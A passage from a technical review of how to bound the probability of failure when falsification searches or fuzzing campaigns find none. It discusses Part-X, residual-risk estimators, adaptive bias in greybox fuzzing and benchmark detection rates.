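Part-X, the algorithm by Pedrielli and colleagues, fits many such models, each to a small part of the input space. This allows for a margin that jumps or behaves differently from one part of the space to another. It works as follows:

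1. Start with the whole space as one region, spread some tests across it and fit a Gaussian process to their margins.
2. Add tests one at a time where the model suggests that the margin might fall furthest below the lowest value so far, and refit the model after each.
3. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible margins in the region. If even the lowest is positive, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is negative, classify it as violating the requirement.
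4. Cut each undecided region into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension, and repeat the procedure in each part.
5. Keep testing the classified regions, mostly where the model gives failure a higher probability, and reopen any whose classification no longer holds.

The program stops when it has used up its budget, classified every region or reached the minimum region size. It then estimates the failing volume, the share of the space where the system fails. It can add up the violating and undecided regions, which gives a cautious estimate, or use the models to predict where the margin is negative.

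Pedrielli and colleagues first tried Part-X on three standard mathematical functions of two variables, with up to 5,000 evaluations in each of 50 repetitions. For two of the functions, the models' predictions gave failing areas of 1.628 and 0.304, compared with 1.626 and 0.302 from 150,000 random points. Adding up the areas of the regions was much less accurate, and overstated the second area almost fourfold.

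On the third function, whose failures lie in separate regions, the models gave about 17.7 and the random points 17.0. Random sampling should be accurate to about 0.1 here, yet the reported standard error for Part-X was below 0.0001. That standard error measures how closely the 50 repetitions agreed, so it does not include any error they all share.

The more realistic test was a system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive. The disturbances were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Lowering the starting altitude makes failures more common. Part-X again had up to 5,000 runs per repetition, and Pedrielli and colleagues report 250,000 samples for the uniform random estimates.

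| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X repetitions with a failure (of 50) | Uniform repetitions with a failure (of 50) | Part-X failing volume (per million) | Uniform failing volume (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 679 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
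| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part-X did very well as a search. At 2,338 feet, only about one in 86 batches of 5,000 uniform tests would hit a failure, so the uniform repetitions must have used far more tests than those of Part-X, and they still found failures less often. Part-X's estimates were accurate where failures were fairly common. Where failures were rare, its estimates were higher than those from uniform sampling, about five times as high at 2,338.2 feet, which is at least an error on the safe side.

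The results at 2,338.5 feet are the closest to the market team's situation, because no run failed. Part-X gave an interval of 0 to 8.8 per million for the failing volume. Its 50 repetitions used up to 250,000 runs in total. If the same number of random tests had all passed, they would have put the failing volume below 12 per million without a model of the margin. At 2,350 feet, the Part-X interval ends at 0.048 per million, which is 1/250 of the random-test limit. That improvement depends entirely on the models being right about the untested points.

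Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits on the volume Part-X misclassifies. They assume that the margin is bounded and smooth within each of a collection of regions, that the main parameters of the Gaussian processes are known, and that the initial tests produce models that pass cross-validation. In practice, users have to estimate these parameters from the runs. The proof also relies on a general result about randomly chosen samples. Part-X chooses many of its tests by optimisation, and the proof does not appear to correct for this.

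The failing volume equals the failure probability only if P is uniform over the space. At 2,300 feet, about 0.07% of the initial attitudes lead to a crash. If pilots enter dives at those attitudes 20 times as often as they would under a uniform distribution, p is about 1.4%. The correction is easy when the tester has a disturbance model. The regions are simple boxes, so the tester can add up their probabilities under P instead of their volumes.

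The paper mostly treats the failing volume as the probability of a failure, but its conclusion calls it the probability that a failing input exists. At 2,300 feet a failing input certainly exists, since every repetition found one, but the volume is only 0.0007.

### A confidence that no failure exists

*Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang and Arcaini, 2021) estimates the probability that no failing input exists when a falsifier has found none. The method fits a Gaussian process to the falsifier's runs, looks for points where the fitted model predicts low margins, and calculates the probability that the margins at all these points are positive. The paper uses this probability as its confidence that the system cannot fail. Zhang and Arcaini applied the method to several existing falsifiers to see how much confidence each could provide and how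 much that confidence varied between repetitions.

Engineers can use the measure to answer a question they ask after a clean search, without running more simulations. However, a confidence of 95% does not limit p. There is still a 5% chance that failures exist, and they could be extremely rare or occur in a fifth of all runs. Two systems can therefore have the same confidence but very different failure probabilities.

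The figure is also conditional on the Gaussian process, which is fitted only to margins from the places the search visited. In the decoy, those margins lie between 0.1 and 0.3. A model fitted to them would probably give almost no weight to a margin of −1 elsewhere, so the confidence would be high. Zhang and Arcaini tested the soundness of their measure experimentally. Such tests can show that it works on the chosen systems, but not whether the model suits a new one.

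### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction does not require trusting a model of the margin, but it again requires random tests. The tester starts with any method of predicting margins, which may use all the runs from a directed search, and then draws 99 new runs from P. For each new run, the tester records the error, which is the predicted margin minus the actual margin. The chance that the error on one further random run exceeds the fifth largest of the 99 is at most 5%. Subtracting the fifth largest error from a prediction therefore gives a lower limit on the margin that is correct for at least 95% of random runs, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure.

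The method works because the 100 random runs are interchangeable, so the last one is as likely as any other to have one of the five largest errors. It works even if the predictions are poor, though the limit may then be too low to be useful. It fails if the 99 runs come from an optimiser, because they are then not interchangeable with runs under P. If the distribution q that produced them is known, weighting them by P(x)/q(x) can correct for this, but q must again be able to produce everything that P can.

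Pedrielli and colleagues complain that searches do not explain what it means to find no failures, but they list an earlier falsifier as one possible exception. It uses conformal regression to estimate the highest and lowest margins in each region, then eliminates the region, keeps it as safe or divides it further. Each decision to keep or eliminate a region has a probabilistic guarantee. The user must supply the distribution from which the method samples, so the guarantee depends on how the runs are drawn as well as how many there are.

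### Coverage scores

Some testers use a coverage score to decide when to stop a search that has found no failures. Corso and colleagues include the score among the geometric measures in their survey and write that testing can end when it gets close to 1.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Because it is hard to calculate in many dimensions, testers often lay a grid over the space and average the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, capping each distance at the grid spacing. The score computed from this average reaches 1 when every grid point has a test. A coarse grid needs few tests to reach that score. For example, a grid with two points for each of three disturbances needs only eight.

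Star discrepancy measures how evenly tests are spread over a space. Each box inside the space contains some share of the tests and some share of the volume, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between these two shares over all boxes, usually only those that share a particular corner with the whole space. The coverage score is 1 minus the discrepancy. In *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dang compares three sets of 100 points. Two sequences designed to be even have discrepancies of 0.048 and 0.05, and points from an ordinary random-number generator have a discrepancy of 0.1. Dang says that when testing finds no bug, coverage makes it possible to quantify the system's "correctness degree".

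Neither score can bound p by itself, because both depend only on where the tests are. For example, a system could pass within a tiny distance of each of the 100 points in the set with a discrepancy of 0.05, and fail everywhere else. All 100 tests would pass and the coverage score would be 0.95, but p would be almost 1 under a uniform distribution. A system that never fails, for which p is 0, would have the same coverage score.

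An assumption about the failure set can turn coverage into a bound. If the failures fill a box of the kind used to define star discrepancy, and no test has landed in it, then its volume is at most 0.05. But if 100 random tests find no failures, the failing volume is below 0.03 at 95% confidence, whatever its shape. Dispersion becomes useful when the tester knows a Lipschitz constant L. If every point is within m/L of a test, where m is the smallest margin, the covering argument shows that the system is safe throughout the space.

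Another rule is to stop when new runs hardly increase the score. It is meant for systems that can reach only a small part of their possible states, where the score would never come close to 1. But the score also stops growing when an optimiser is stuck. The search in the decoy would meet this rule soon after reaching 0.2, without having found the failures.

Coverage is more useful for guiding the search. Dang divides the space into regions and sends more runs to those with few tests or low margins, so the search is less likely to use all its runs in one place. The user sets how much weight each criterion gets. If the program also draws a fixed share of its runs from P, the tester can combine this kind of search with the 3W/n bound.

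## Fuzzing experiments that applied random-sample estimates to adaptive searches

Security engineers use fuzzing, a testing method that can be random or directed, often by changing a setting in the same program. Researchers have therefore been able to apply formulas meant for random tests to directed searches and measure the error.

### Blackbox and greybox fuzzers

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other errors. A fuzzer usually starts from a few valid files, called seeds, and makes new inputs by randomly changing parts of them.

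A blackbox fuzzer mutates the same seeds for the whole campaign, so its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that a greybox fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input executes. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and may mutate it to produce later inputs. Greybox fuzzing is thus a directed search, although it looks for new code instead of a smaller margin. Google, Microsoft and Amazon use it because it finds vulnerabilities efficiently.

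Most fuzzing campaigns eventually stop finding anything, and someone must decide when to end them. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, calls this decision mostly a judgement call that requires experience and guesswork. He asks what use a campaign is if it exposes no vulnerabilities, and draws on ecology to answer.

### Species, coverage and residual risk

Böhme compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of rain forest insects. The ecologist catches a sample and sorts it into species. If many species turn up only once, the sample probably missed many more. In fuzzing, each input is a caught insect, and the species are whatever the tester wants to discover, such as program branches, paths or bugs. Böhme assumes that the rare species already found indicate how much remains to be found.

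Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define three quantities for a campaign that has found no bug:

- The residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a bug.
- The discovery probability is the probability that the next input reveals anything new, whether a bug or unexecuted code.
- The coverage rate is the expected number of new things the next input reveals.

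These quantities satisfy

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

Suppose the next input has a 1% chance of entering a function with 50 branches that no input has executed, and nothing else is left to discover. The discovery probability is 1%, but the coverage rate is 0.5 new branches per input. If the function contains a bug that one in ten visits triggers, the residual risk is 0.1%.

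The first inequality is true by definition if bugs count as species. In practice, testers estimate the discovery probability from code coverage alone, so the inequality also requires that an input that triggers a bug reaches new code, which is not always true. Once the inputs have covered every line, the chance of reaching new code is zero, but an unusual value in the next input can still crash the program.

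### The Good-Turing estimate

Testers cannot observe the coverage rate directly, but they can approximate it with the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of singletons (program elements that exactly one input has covered) divided by the number of inputs, n. If a blackbox fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and 12 branches are singletons, the estimated coverage rate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. By the chain of inequalities, the residual risk should then be at most about 0.12%.

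To see why this works, suppose each input covers a given branch with probability p. The chance that exactly one of n inputs covers it is n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 inputs all miss the branch and the next one covers it. Summing this over all branches gives the expected coverage rate after n − 1 inputs. The calculation uses the same p for every input, so it requires a fixed distribution.

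*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the textbook The Fuzzing Book, uses the estimate to quantify the residual risk of a campaign that has found no vulnerabilities. A tester can choose a threshold, such as one in a million, and end the campaign once the estimate falls below it.

Lee and Böhme credit Good-Turing with the first non-trivial upper bound on residual risk in software testing. For a blackbox fuzzer, however, the binomial bound already provides one and is often tighter. In the example, 10,000 clean inputs put the chance that the next one triggers a bug below 3/n, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence, whatever the coverage. Good-Turing gives a lower figure only when there are fewer than three singletons. Its advantage is that it distinguishes a program whose code the fuzzer has exhausted from one in which the fuzzer still finds new code every minute. The binomial bound is the same for both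 after the same number of clean inputs.

The Good-Turing estimate is also not a confidence limit, so it can be too low even when the distribution is fixed. It is zero if there are no singletons, just as an importance sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero. Lee and Böhme consider a zero estimate meaningless here and replace it with 1/n.

### What happens when the fuzzer adapts

Although the ecological methods assume a fixed distribution, Böhme tried them on AFL, a greybox fuzzer, in his 2018 article. He ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and reported that the estimates had reasonably low bias, which shrank as the campaigns grew longer. He described the study as preliminary.

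Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion. According to Lee and Böhme, the study tested six widely used open-source libraries, which process fonts, JSON data, network packets, PNG images, XML documents and compressed files. None crashed in the first billion inputs, so these were the kind of long, crash-free campaigns after which an engineer would want to estimate the remaining risk. Liyanage describes how the researchers modified LibFuzzer, another greybox fuzzer, to calculate the true discovery probability. They could then compare it with the Good-Turing estimate and with one based on Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an event that has not occurred in n trials at 1/(n + 2).

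The risk estimates were systematically and substantially too low. Böhme and colleagues write that an engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the maximum allowed risk is "vastly misled". The campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer to bring the real risk down to that level.

They call the cause adaptive bias. The chance of triggering a particular bug rises during a greybox campaign because the fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries. Suppose that one in a million mutations of the original seed passes a check in the program, that one in a thousand mutations of an input past the check triggers a bug, and that there is nothing else to discover. If a greybox fuzzer first passes the check on input 1,000,000, saves that input as a seed, and then mutates the new seed half the time, the next input has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the bug.

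If there is only one branch behind the check, that branch is the only singleton, so Good-Turing gives one in a million, which is 500 times too low. The binomial formula gives three in a million, which is hardly better. Nearly all the clean inputs came from a distribution that the fuzzer has just stopped using, and they contain almost no information about the one it is using now.

Underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate makes the program seem safer than it is, whereas an overestimate makes an engineer fuzz for longer than necessary.

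### Why a later study found the opposite error

In work presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, Lee and Böhme found that Good-Turing substantially overstates the risk. The two results are compatible because their experiment used blackbox fuzzing. They switched off the coverage guidance in the fuzzer AFL++ and removed the stages that mutate inputs in a set order, so the inputs were independent draws from a fixed distribution and adaptive bias could not occur.

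The overestimate comes from dependence between parts of a program. When an input enters a function for the first time, it usually executes many new branches at once, and Good-Turing counts each of them as a separate singleton. In an example from the paper, the 100th input is the first to enter a section with about 1,000 elements. The number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

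Their alternative counts the inputs that covered at least one singleton, instead of counting the singletons. In the example, that number rises only from 2 to 3, so the estimate is 0.03. The idea comes from a method the statisticians Ma and Chao developed with classical Chinese poetry in mind, where several rare characters can appear in the same line.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates on eight programs, with 20 campaigns for each. To measure the true discovery probability after n inputs, they generated another n and counted how many reached code that the first n had missed. On the font library Freetype2, one campaign had 425 singletons after 24 hours, but only 59 inputs had covered any of them. Of the next n inputs, 58 reached new code, so Good-Turing was about seven times too high and the new estimate was almost exactly right. On the image library Libpng, one campaign had nine singletons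 after an hour, covered by eight inputs. Ten of the next n inputs reached new code, so both estimates were slightly too low.

Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The improvement ranged from a factor of about 60 on the database program Sqlite3 to almost nothing on Libpng, where fewer elements depend on one another. The choice of estimate could greatly change the stopping time. On Sqlite3, the true discovery probability fell to one in a thousand after about 6 minutes on average. The new estimate reached that threshold after 7 minutes and Good-Turing after almost 6 hours.

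Even the better estimate was far above the residual risk, the actual chance of finding a bug. In a separate test on four programs with bugs that blackbox fuzzing could find within a day, its average error was about 40 to 350 times the residual risk, compared with about 120 to 3,600 times for Good-Turing. Most newly reached code contains no bug, so even a good estimate of the discovery probability is a very loose upper limit on the residual risk.

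The two biases can occur together in a greybox campaign and partly cancel out. In the example with the check, suppose that 1,000 branches lie behind it and always run together. The first input to pass the check turns all of them into singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate becomes 1 in 1,000. That is twice the true figure of 1 in 2,000, whereas the original estimate was 500 times too low. If the tester corrects only for dependence, by counting the single input that covered the branches, the estimate drops back to 1 in 1,000,000.

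### Corrected estimates for greybox campaigns

A greybox fuzzer behaves like a blackbox fuzzer between one new seed and the next. Böhme and colleagues used this similarity to construct two kinds of corrected estimate.

The Reset estimator ignores older data and counts singletons only among the inputs generated since one of the most recent seeds was added. The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate estimate for each seed by dividing the number of singletons among that seed's mutations by the number of mutations. If there are no singletons, it uses Laplace's rule instead. It then averages the estimates, weighting each seed by the fuzzer's chance of choosing it next.

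In the example with the check, suppose the fuzzer has mutated the new seed 1,000 times, and every mutation has covered the same code without triggering the bug. The local estimate for that seed is 1/1,002. The fuzzer chooses the seed half the time, so the overall estimate is about 1 in 2,000, which is correct. But immediately after the fuzzer adds the seed, there are no mutations to count, so the formula printed by Lee and Böhme gives the seed a discovery probability of 1. This makes the overall estimate about 0.5, which is 1,000 times too high.

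Lee and Böhme tested both estimators, and a version of Mean Local that corrects for dependence, in 24-hour greybox campaigns. The table shows the estimators' average logarithmic errors, converted into factors.

| Program | Reset: times too low | Mean Local: times too high | Mean Local corrected for dependence: times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 180 | 28 | 2.3 |
| Freetype2 | 310 | 30 | 10 |
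| Libxml2 | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| Libjpeg | 7,400 | 38 | 22 |
| Zlib | 8,500 | 600 | 600 |
| Libpcap | 190,000 | 13 | 11 |
| Jsoncpp | 1,200 | 740 | 680 |
| Libpng | 29,000 | 45 | 42 |

Reset's estimates were too low on every program, by a factor of at least 100. The formula may be part of the reason. As Lee and Böhme print it, Reset counts singletons only in the recent stretch of inputs but divides by all the inputs since the campaign began. If there are five singletons in the last 10,000 of a million inputs, this gives 5 in a million instead of 5 in 10,000. Lee and Böhme also used the shortest possible stretch, from the latest seed onwards, although this was within the range Böhme and colleagues recommend.

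Mean Local erred in the safer direction. Correcting for dependence helped a great deal on the programs where it had also helped in blackbox fuzzing, but made no difference on Zlib. Lee and Böhme attribute the remaining error partly to the frequent arrival of seeds that the fuzzer has not yet mutated. None of these methods reliably produced estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. An engineer who needs a dependable stopping rule should not use Reset but could use Mean Local, which would mean fuzzing for much longer than necessary.

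### Predicting the rest of a campaign

Another approach uses how new coverage slows over time. Liyanage found that the discovery probability roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of inputs reduces it by about the same factor. Straight lines fitted on logarithmic scales to the first 10,000 inputs of billion-input campaigns explained more than 97% of the variance for most programs.

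*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a prediction method that allows for adaptive bias. They shuffle the order of the coverage records within a stretch of a greybox campaign. Each program element is still covered as often, but the upward trend within the stretch is gone, so the records resemble a blackbox campaign with the stretch's average distribution. They estimate the coverage rate from many such stretches, fit a straight line on logarithmic scales and extend it. Longer stretches provide more data but also mix together more changes in the distribution.

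They ran thirty week-long campaigns on each of five programs. On four of the five, the new method's error was at least ten times smaller than that of an existing method from ecology. The new method did especially well on long-range predictions, up to three times the length of the campaign so far.

This is good evidence that the method can help testers decide whether more fuzzing is worth the computing time, but it is weaker evidence about rare bugs. The line summarises the campaign so far, and in the example, nothing in the first 999,999 inputs would have indicated that the next one would pass the check and sharply raise the chance of finding the bug.

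### Whether the bias fades

Liyanage reports a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as a fuzzing campaign goes on, under assumptions he considers realistic. He later proposed that testers could recognise the bias as negligible when the number of elements covered exactly once equals the number covered exactly twice.

The proposal rests on a theorem about programs in which every element is equally easy to reach. In such a program with 1,000 elements, the number of singletons equals the number of elements covered exactly twice when the fuzzer has covered each element twice on average. About 271 elements are then singletons, another 271 have been covered exactly twice, and 135 have not been covered. From that point on, singletons outnumber undiscovered elements, so the tester can use the number of singletons as an upper limit on how many remain.

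In a real program, by contrast, another 5,000 elements could lie behind a check that the fuzzer has never passed. The two counts would still become equal at the same point, but 5,135 elements would be undiscovered instead of 135. The search in the decoy had the same weakness, since its record contained no information about the region it had not reached.

At a workshop in February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues presented a plan for testing the proposal in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. The paper is a registered report, written before the experiments, so it contains no results. They will run AFL++ with and without coverage feedback and check whether the estimates of how much code is reachable agree once the two counts are equal. Two estimates can agree and both be wrong, so they will also generate ten artificial programs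 whose reachable code they know in advance. They will run 30 campaigns on each program, each lasting seven days, or up to fourteen days if the counts are not yet equal.

Attanayake and colleagues say it is unclear whether adaptive bias falls steadily, and that it could level off or grow again. Even a favourable result would concern estimates of reachable code, so it would not directly show that estimates of residual risk are accurate at the same point.

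### The fuzzer's next input and the user's

All the risks in these studies refer to the next input the fuzzer generates, so they are probabilities under q, the fuzzer's own distribution, whereas the failure probability p depends on the inputs that people give the program. The risk in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) is also a probability under q. The paper covers fuzzers that look for differences in behaviour between similar inputs, and estimates how likely the fuzzer is to observe a larger difference if it continues for one or more steps.

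Suppose an image viewer crashes on any valid picture more than 20,000 pixels wide. A fuzzer that starts from small pictures might produce such a file once in a billion inputs, but at a mapping agency where one picture in a hundred is that wide, p is 1%. The fuzzer's crash rate can also be higher than p, if it keeps triggering a crash with a damaged file header that no camera or editing program ever writes. If the concern is a deliberate attack, there may be no suitable P, because the attacker chooses the input.

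Even when the residual risk is small, a fuzzer can still be likely to find a bug soon. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands an upper limit on this risk of one in 100 million. At that level, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second would trigger a bug about once every 28 hours. When Böhme wrote, OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. If each project received about 200 billion of them, a risk of one in 100 million would mean about 2,000 crashing inputs per project every day.

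## How often searches miss failures known to exist

The detection power of the market team's search is the probability that the optimiser would have found a collapse if the market could produce one. Detection power is always defined for a specific kind of failure and a specific search budget. Testers can't determine it from a search that found no failures, so they have to measure it on systems they already know can fail.

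### Falsifiers on shared benchmarks

The developers of falsification tools compare them every year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools searched for inputs that made simulated cars, aircraft and medical devices violate requirements. Each team ran its own tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The teams submitted their failing inputs, and an organiser checked most of them. The report also gives results for uniform random testing.

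The tools work in different ways. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the simulator and checks what it finds on the simulator itself. ATheNA combines the margin with goals its developers write by hand. ForeSee uses tree search, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and ConBO-LS uses Gaussian processes. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. For five of the requirements, the table shows how many of ten attempts found a failure, with all inputs in a fixed format.

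| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| At low engine speed, car stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| At low engine speed, car stays below 65 for 20 seconds | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
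| A rule about the gaps in a line of five cars | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The budgets were not quite equal. ConBO-LS shared its 1,500 runs among all the requirements on a model, and CRLFal had a limit of 100 runs per attempt.

Directed search did best on the speed limit of 120. Random testing found no failure in 15,000 runs, while CRLFal needed about 31 runs on average and GLLMPro found a failure on its first run every time. Judging by the goals that ATheNA's developers wrote for this requirement, the car has to hold a high throttle for many seconds without braking to exceed the limit, which random signals almost never do. A language model given the signal names can guess this input. This public benchmark may also have been in GPT-5's training data.

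Random testing needed about 19 runs on average to find a violation of the engine-speed limit, so roughly 5% of random inputs cause a failure. ForeSee still found none in three of its ten attempts, with up to 1,500 runs in each. Applying the binomial formula to one of those three searches would have given a failure probability below 0.2%, more than 25 times too low. GLLMPro also missed the failure in the line of cars three times, although random testing needed only about 37 runs to find it.

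The report covers 29 requirements in the fixed format. Random testing found a failure in all ten attempts for 15 of them, so an optimiser could add little there except speed. It never found a failure for another eight, but other tools did for six of those. A comparison that leaves out random testing therefore cannot show how much of a tool's success comes from its search method.

How often a search finds a failure also depends on the form of the inputs. One requirement is that the transmission must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing took about 20 runs to break this requirement when the throttle and brake signals were constant between jumps. When teams could choose the shape of the signals, it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, or about once in 14,400 runs.

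Even the same tool on the same problem can give different results. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that ARIsTEO, with freely chosen signal shapes, broke the speed limit of 65 in all ten attempts. In the 2026 edition it broke the limit in none, although random testing needed only about 185 runs to do so. The two reports describe the same settings for ARIsTEO and do not explain the change. A mistake in the set-up is a plausible cause, and nobody would have noticed it on a system with no known failures.

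In 2025, a tool called FReaK tested a steam condenser's pressure controller and made the pressure leave its permitted range in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average. Every other tool that tried found no failure. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool found a failure that year, so someone who read only the 2026 results would see no evidence that the system can fail. No tool has yet found a failure in SB2, one of the artificial models, but nobody has shown that it contains one, so those searches cannot be counted as misses.

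### A bound of zero on a system that fails

Part-X estimates what share of the input space fails. Pedrielli and colleagues suggested that it could evaluate the tests generated by other tools, including in competitions. Part-X was the only entrant to estimate this share, and some of its estimates in the competition reports are plainly wrong.

For a transmission requirement about second gear, Part-X found a failure in all ten attempts, yet its 95% interval for the share of inputs that fail runs from 0 to 0. Random testing needed about 74 runs to find a failure, which implies that more than 1% of inputs fail. Part-X gives the same interval for a requirement on the line of cars, although it found a failure in every attempt there too. It also gives that interval for the steam condenser with free signal shapes, where it found no failures but FReaK did, so the share is not exactly zero.

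Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these intervals in depth. The number of inputs may partly explain the errors. The F-16 experiment, in which Part-X did well, had three disturbances, while the transmission signals in the fixed format need about 14 numbers. A Gaussian process has to make estimates across far more unsampled space in 14 dimensions than in three. Whatever the cause, if a search can report an upper limit of zero after finding failures, there is little reason to trust the same limit when it finds none.

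### Success rates after tuning

Many benchmark results come from tools whose developers already knew a failure existed. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) tested two methods on 37 requirements, with ten attempts each and a limit of one hour. DTFal fits a decision tree to random runs, looks for the branch with negative or near-zero margins, and draws more random runs from that part of the input space. It found violations of 33 of the 37 requirements. NNFal searches a neural network trained to imitate the system, and it found violations of 14 of the 24 requirements it could handle.

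In one case, a line of cars with adaptive cruise control had to stay in order without colliding. None of 2,000 random runs produced a failure, but both methods found one in every attempt. DTFal took about 1.5 seconds on average.

Kundu and colleagues chose DTFal's settings by trial and error to find a failure in as few runs as possible. ATheNA's developers wrote its search goals after reverse-engineering each model. Both methods are reasonable in a competition to find failures quickly, but an engineer with a new system cannot keep adjusting the search until it finds a failure, because the system may not contain one. The published success rates therefore probably overstate how often the same tools would find failures in a new system that has them.

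Competitions in testing ordinary software produce comparable figures. In the category of Test-Comp (2026) where tools try to reach an error in a C program, FuSeBMC scored highest, with 1,486 of 1,895 possible points (78%). Symbiotic and Fizzer came next, with about 60% each.

### Go-Explore at a pedestrian crossing

A search can also miss failures because its reward doesn't guide it toward them. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied this with a simulated car that approaches a crossing at 25 mph while a pedestrian tries to cross. The disturbances were the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

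AST rewards likely disturbances, but a well-designed car hits the pedestrian only after a series of unlikely ones, so the reward can lead the search away from collisions. Developers often compensate with a hand-made heuristic. The heuristic here was a smaller penalty for runs that ended with the pedestrian close to the car, and Koren and Kochenderfer switched it off in two of their three scenarios.

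They then compared deep reinforcement learning and tree search with Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on video games with very rare rewards. Go-Explore keeps a pool of points it has reached in earlier runs. It picks one, favouring points that look promising or that it has seldom tried, and replays the disturbances that led there. It then continues with random disturbances and adds any new points it reaches to the pool. It can therefore build on a promising half-finished run without needing a reward at every step.

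Deep reinforcement learning, tree search and Go-Explore each ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. In the easy scenario, the heuristic was on and a collision was easy to cause. All three methods found failures quickly; deep reinforcement learning found the most likely collision, and Go-Explore did worst. In the medium scenario, the heuristic was off and the pedestrian started two metres further back. Deep reinforcement learning found no collisions, and those found by tree search were more likely than those found by Go-Explore. In the hard scenario, only Go-Explore found a collision.

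The medium and hard scenarios had the same starting positions and both lasted five seconds. The hard one divided this time into 100 steps instead of 50, which gave the search twice as many decisions to make. Because of this change, tree search, the best method in the medium scenario, found no failures in the hard one. A team that measures detection power on a coarse simulation therefore cannot assume the same power on a finer one.

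Koren and Kochenderfer do not report repeating any search, so each "found nothing" is a single miss. A search that succeeds 95% of the time would still miss about once in twenty attempts. The experiment shows that these methods can miss real failures, but a single miss is weak evidence of how often they do.

### Exact verification of small neural networks

In all these comparisons, testers know that a failure exists because some search has found it. Failures that every search missed are not counted, so the searches' measured success rates tend to be too high. A method that either finds a failure or proves there is none avoids this problem.

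In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019), Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake tested image classifiers for adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would still identify them correctly but the network misclassifies them. They translated each network into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that a solver can search the permitted alterations exhaustively.

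For one network that reads handwritten digits, the solver determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example when each pixel could change by at most a tenth of the brightness range. It found that 438 did. A strong gradient attack, which alters the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error, found 411 of these and missed 27. Just under 200 of the 438 required no search because the network misread the original image, so the attack missed roughly one in ten of the rest.

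The attack found nothing on 9,589 images, and only 27 of these, about 0.3%, were vulnerable. This share is low partly because the attack was powerful and partly because few images were vulnerable to begin with. On a less robust network, a much larger share of the images on which the same attack found nothing could be vulnerable. Exact verification quickly becomes too slow as networks grow, so it cannot provide such counts for most systems engineers want to test.

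### Planted failures

When testers can't locate all the failures, they can add some themselves and count how many the search finds. Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022), in *Mutation Analysis*, argue for doing this systematically in fuzzing. Mutation analysis makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different comparison sign. A test kills a mutant if it detects the changed behaviour. The share of mutants that a fuzzer kills estimates how well it detects small coding mistakes.

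The estimate depends on which mutants the tester counts. Some changes do not affect what the program does, so there is no failure to find. Others are so obvious that any input reaching the changed line exposes them. Suppose a fuzzer kills 720 of 1,000 mutants, including 300 obvious ones, and another 100 mutants behave like the original program. The fuzzer kills 72% of all the mutants, 80% after excluding the 100 that behave like the original, and 70% (420 of 600) after also excluding the obvious ones.

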